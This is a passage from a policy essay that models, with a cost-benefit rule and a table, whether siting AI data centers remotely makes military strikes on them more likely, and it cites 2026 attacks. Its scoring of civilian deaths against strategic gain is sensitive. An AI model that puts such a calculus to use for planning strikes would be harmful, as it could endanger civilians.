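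The economic loss from an attack would also be much the same wherever the campus was. Meta has committed more than $50 billion to Hyperion. Cleanview, an energy-data firm quoted by Scientific American, estimates that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, which would be $50 billion to $60 billion a year for a campus of Hyperion's size. The victim and its customers would bear this loss, so it would restrain an attacker only if it also hurt the attacker through sanctions, lost trade or a fall in financial markets. For an enemy trying to damage the American economy, the loss would be a reason to attack.

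Only some of the legal limits on an attacker depend on how many people live nearby. The United Nations Charter generally bans the use of force against another state, whether or not anyone dies. In a war, an attacker must also show that the data center is a military target. Moffet and Travers think attacks on commercial data centers are generally unlawful, partly because a missile can't hit only the military servers in a shared building. UNIDIR is more willing to accept that a shared data center could be a lawful target, if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Of these limits, remote siting weakens only the rule against excessive civilian harm, since there is less harm to weigh.

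An attack would also damage the attacker's relations with other countries, because AI campuses serve foreign customers and may employ foreign staff. UNIDIR adds that armed forces may rent computing in neutral countries, so a state that attacked those data centers could bring new countries into the war. That risk would remain even if the data centers were remote.

### Peace, war and fear for survival

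The decision rule, G > M + R + C, shows when the remaining restraints would be enough. R can include lost trade and diplomatic damage here. The table covers an unwarned night attack on the finished campus and excludes knock-on deaths. As before, each expected death adds half a unit to C, so C is 27.5 in the city and 3 at the remote site. The military cost, M, is 10.

| Situation | Gain (G) | Added retaliation (R) | Total cost, city | Decision, city | Total cost, remote | Decision, remote |
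|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 100 | 200 | 237.5 | Hold back | 213 | Hold back |
| War under way | 40 | 10 | 47.5 | Hold back | 23 | Strike |
| Fear for survival | 1,000 | 200 | 237.5 | Strike | 213 | Strike |

In peacetime, retaliation alone is enough to protect both sites. Location would change the decision to attack only if the attacker expected a much weaker response, of at least 62.5 but less than 87 units. This could happen if the attacker thought it could hide its role, or if the owner was a small country without powerful allies.

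Location matters most in the war already under way, where one more attack brings little extra retaliation and the campus is useful to hit but not vital. With little else to deter it, the attacker would spare the city site, where 55 deaths are expected, but strike the remote one, where 6 are. A warning could remove this difference by cutting expected deaths in the city to 11 and the total cost there to 25.5, low enough that the attacker would strike either site.

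Location may matter less in real wars, because attackers have expected so few deaths in cities. Besides the attacks by Iran, Russia and Ukraine, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, 2026, according to Moffet and Travers. If those forces expected one or two deaths at each, C would have been at most 1 on the scale used here, and moving the buildings to the desert would hardly have changed the sum.

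A state that fears for its survival attacks both sites in the table. Fear of nuclear retaliation could protect both. If R were 2,000, for example, the state would hold back wherever the campus was. Civilian deaths at the site would change its decision only if R were at least 962.5 and less than 987, a narrow range when the stakes are this high and nobody can estimate them precisely.

### Whether distance makes an attack easier to order

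The strongest reason to worry that remote siting invites attack is that the attacker can choose when to strike and whether to give a warning. A night attack with a warning would cause 1 expected death at a finished remote campus, compared with 11 in the city under the same precautions. A government could then destroy some of its rival's most valuable machines and truthfully tell the world that it had tried to kill nobody. Advisers who would have resigned over dead families might accept an attack on an almost empty building. The rival would also find the threat of such an attack easier to believe.

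A skeptic can answer that an attack with few deaths may still be extremely dangerous to the attacker. In the peacetime example, moving the campus lowers the total cost by 24.5 units, but retaliation alone accounts for 200. The skeptic can add that attackers in 2026 struck data centers in cities, so moving a campus out of a city may give up little protection. An AI campus is also likely to be busy when a rival most wants to stop it. Companies are expanding these sites as fast as they can, and a government afraid of an imminent breakthrough would have to attack while the builders were still there.

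Each of these points has a good reply. States retaliate partly because people were killed, so the figure of 200 might be lower for a remote site. All the attackers in 2026 were already at war, so their behavior is weak evidence of whether a state at peace would kill people in a foreign city. Moving to a remote site cuts expected deaths by a quarter during the day and by almost half at night, even if the campus is only partly built. Someone who thinks location changes little has to show that no plausible crisis falls within the range where these reductions would affect the decision to attack.

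Such crises are plausible, but MAIM is probably not mainly about them. A government convinced that a rival was days from dominating it would be unlikely to let 55 deaths stop it, and one deterred by nuclear weapons would hold back regardless of those deaths. Remote siting is more likely to change the decision in a long conventional war, or in a confrontation where one side wants to hurt the other without starting a larger war. In those cases, the owner would lose a modest but real source of protection.

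Builders can further reduce the danger to people by keeping worker housing well away from the campus, finishing construction before they start the machines, and running hospital systems somewhere else. Each measure would save lives in an attack and also leave the attacker with fewer deaths to justify.
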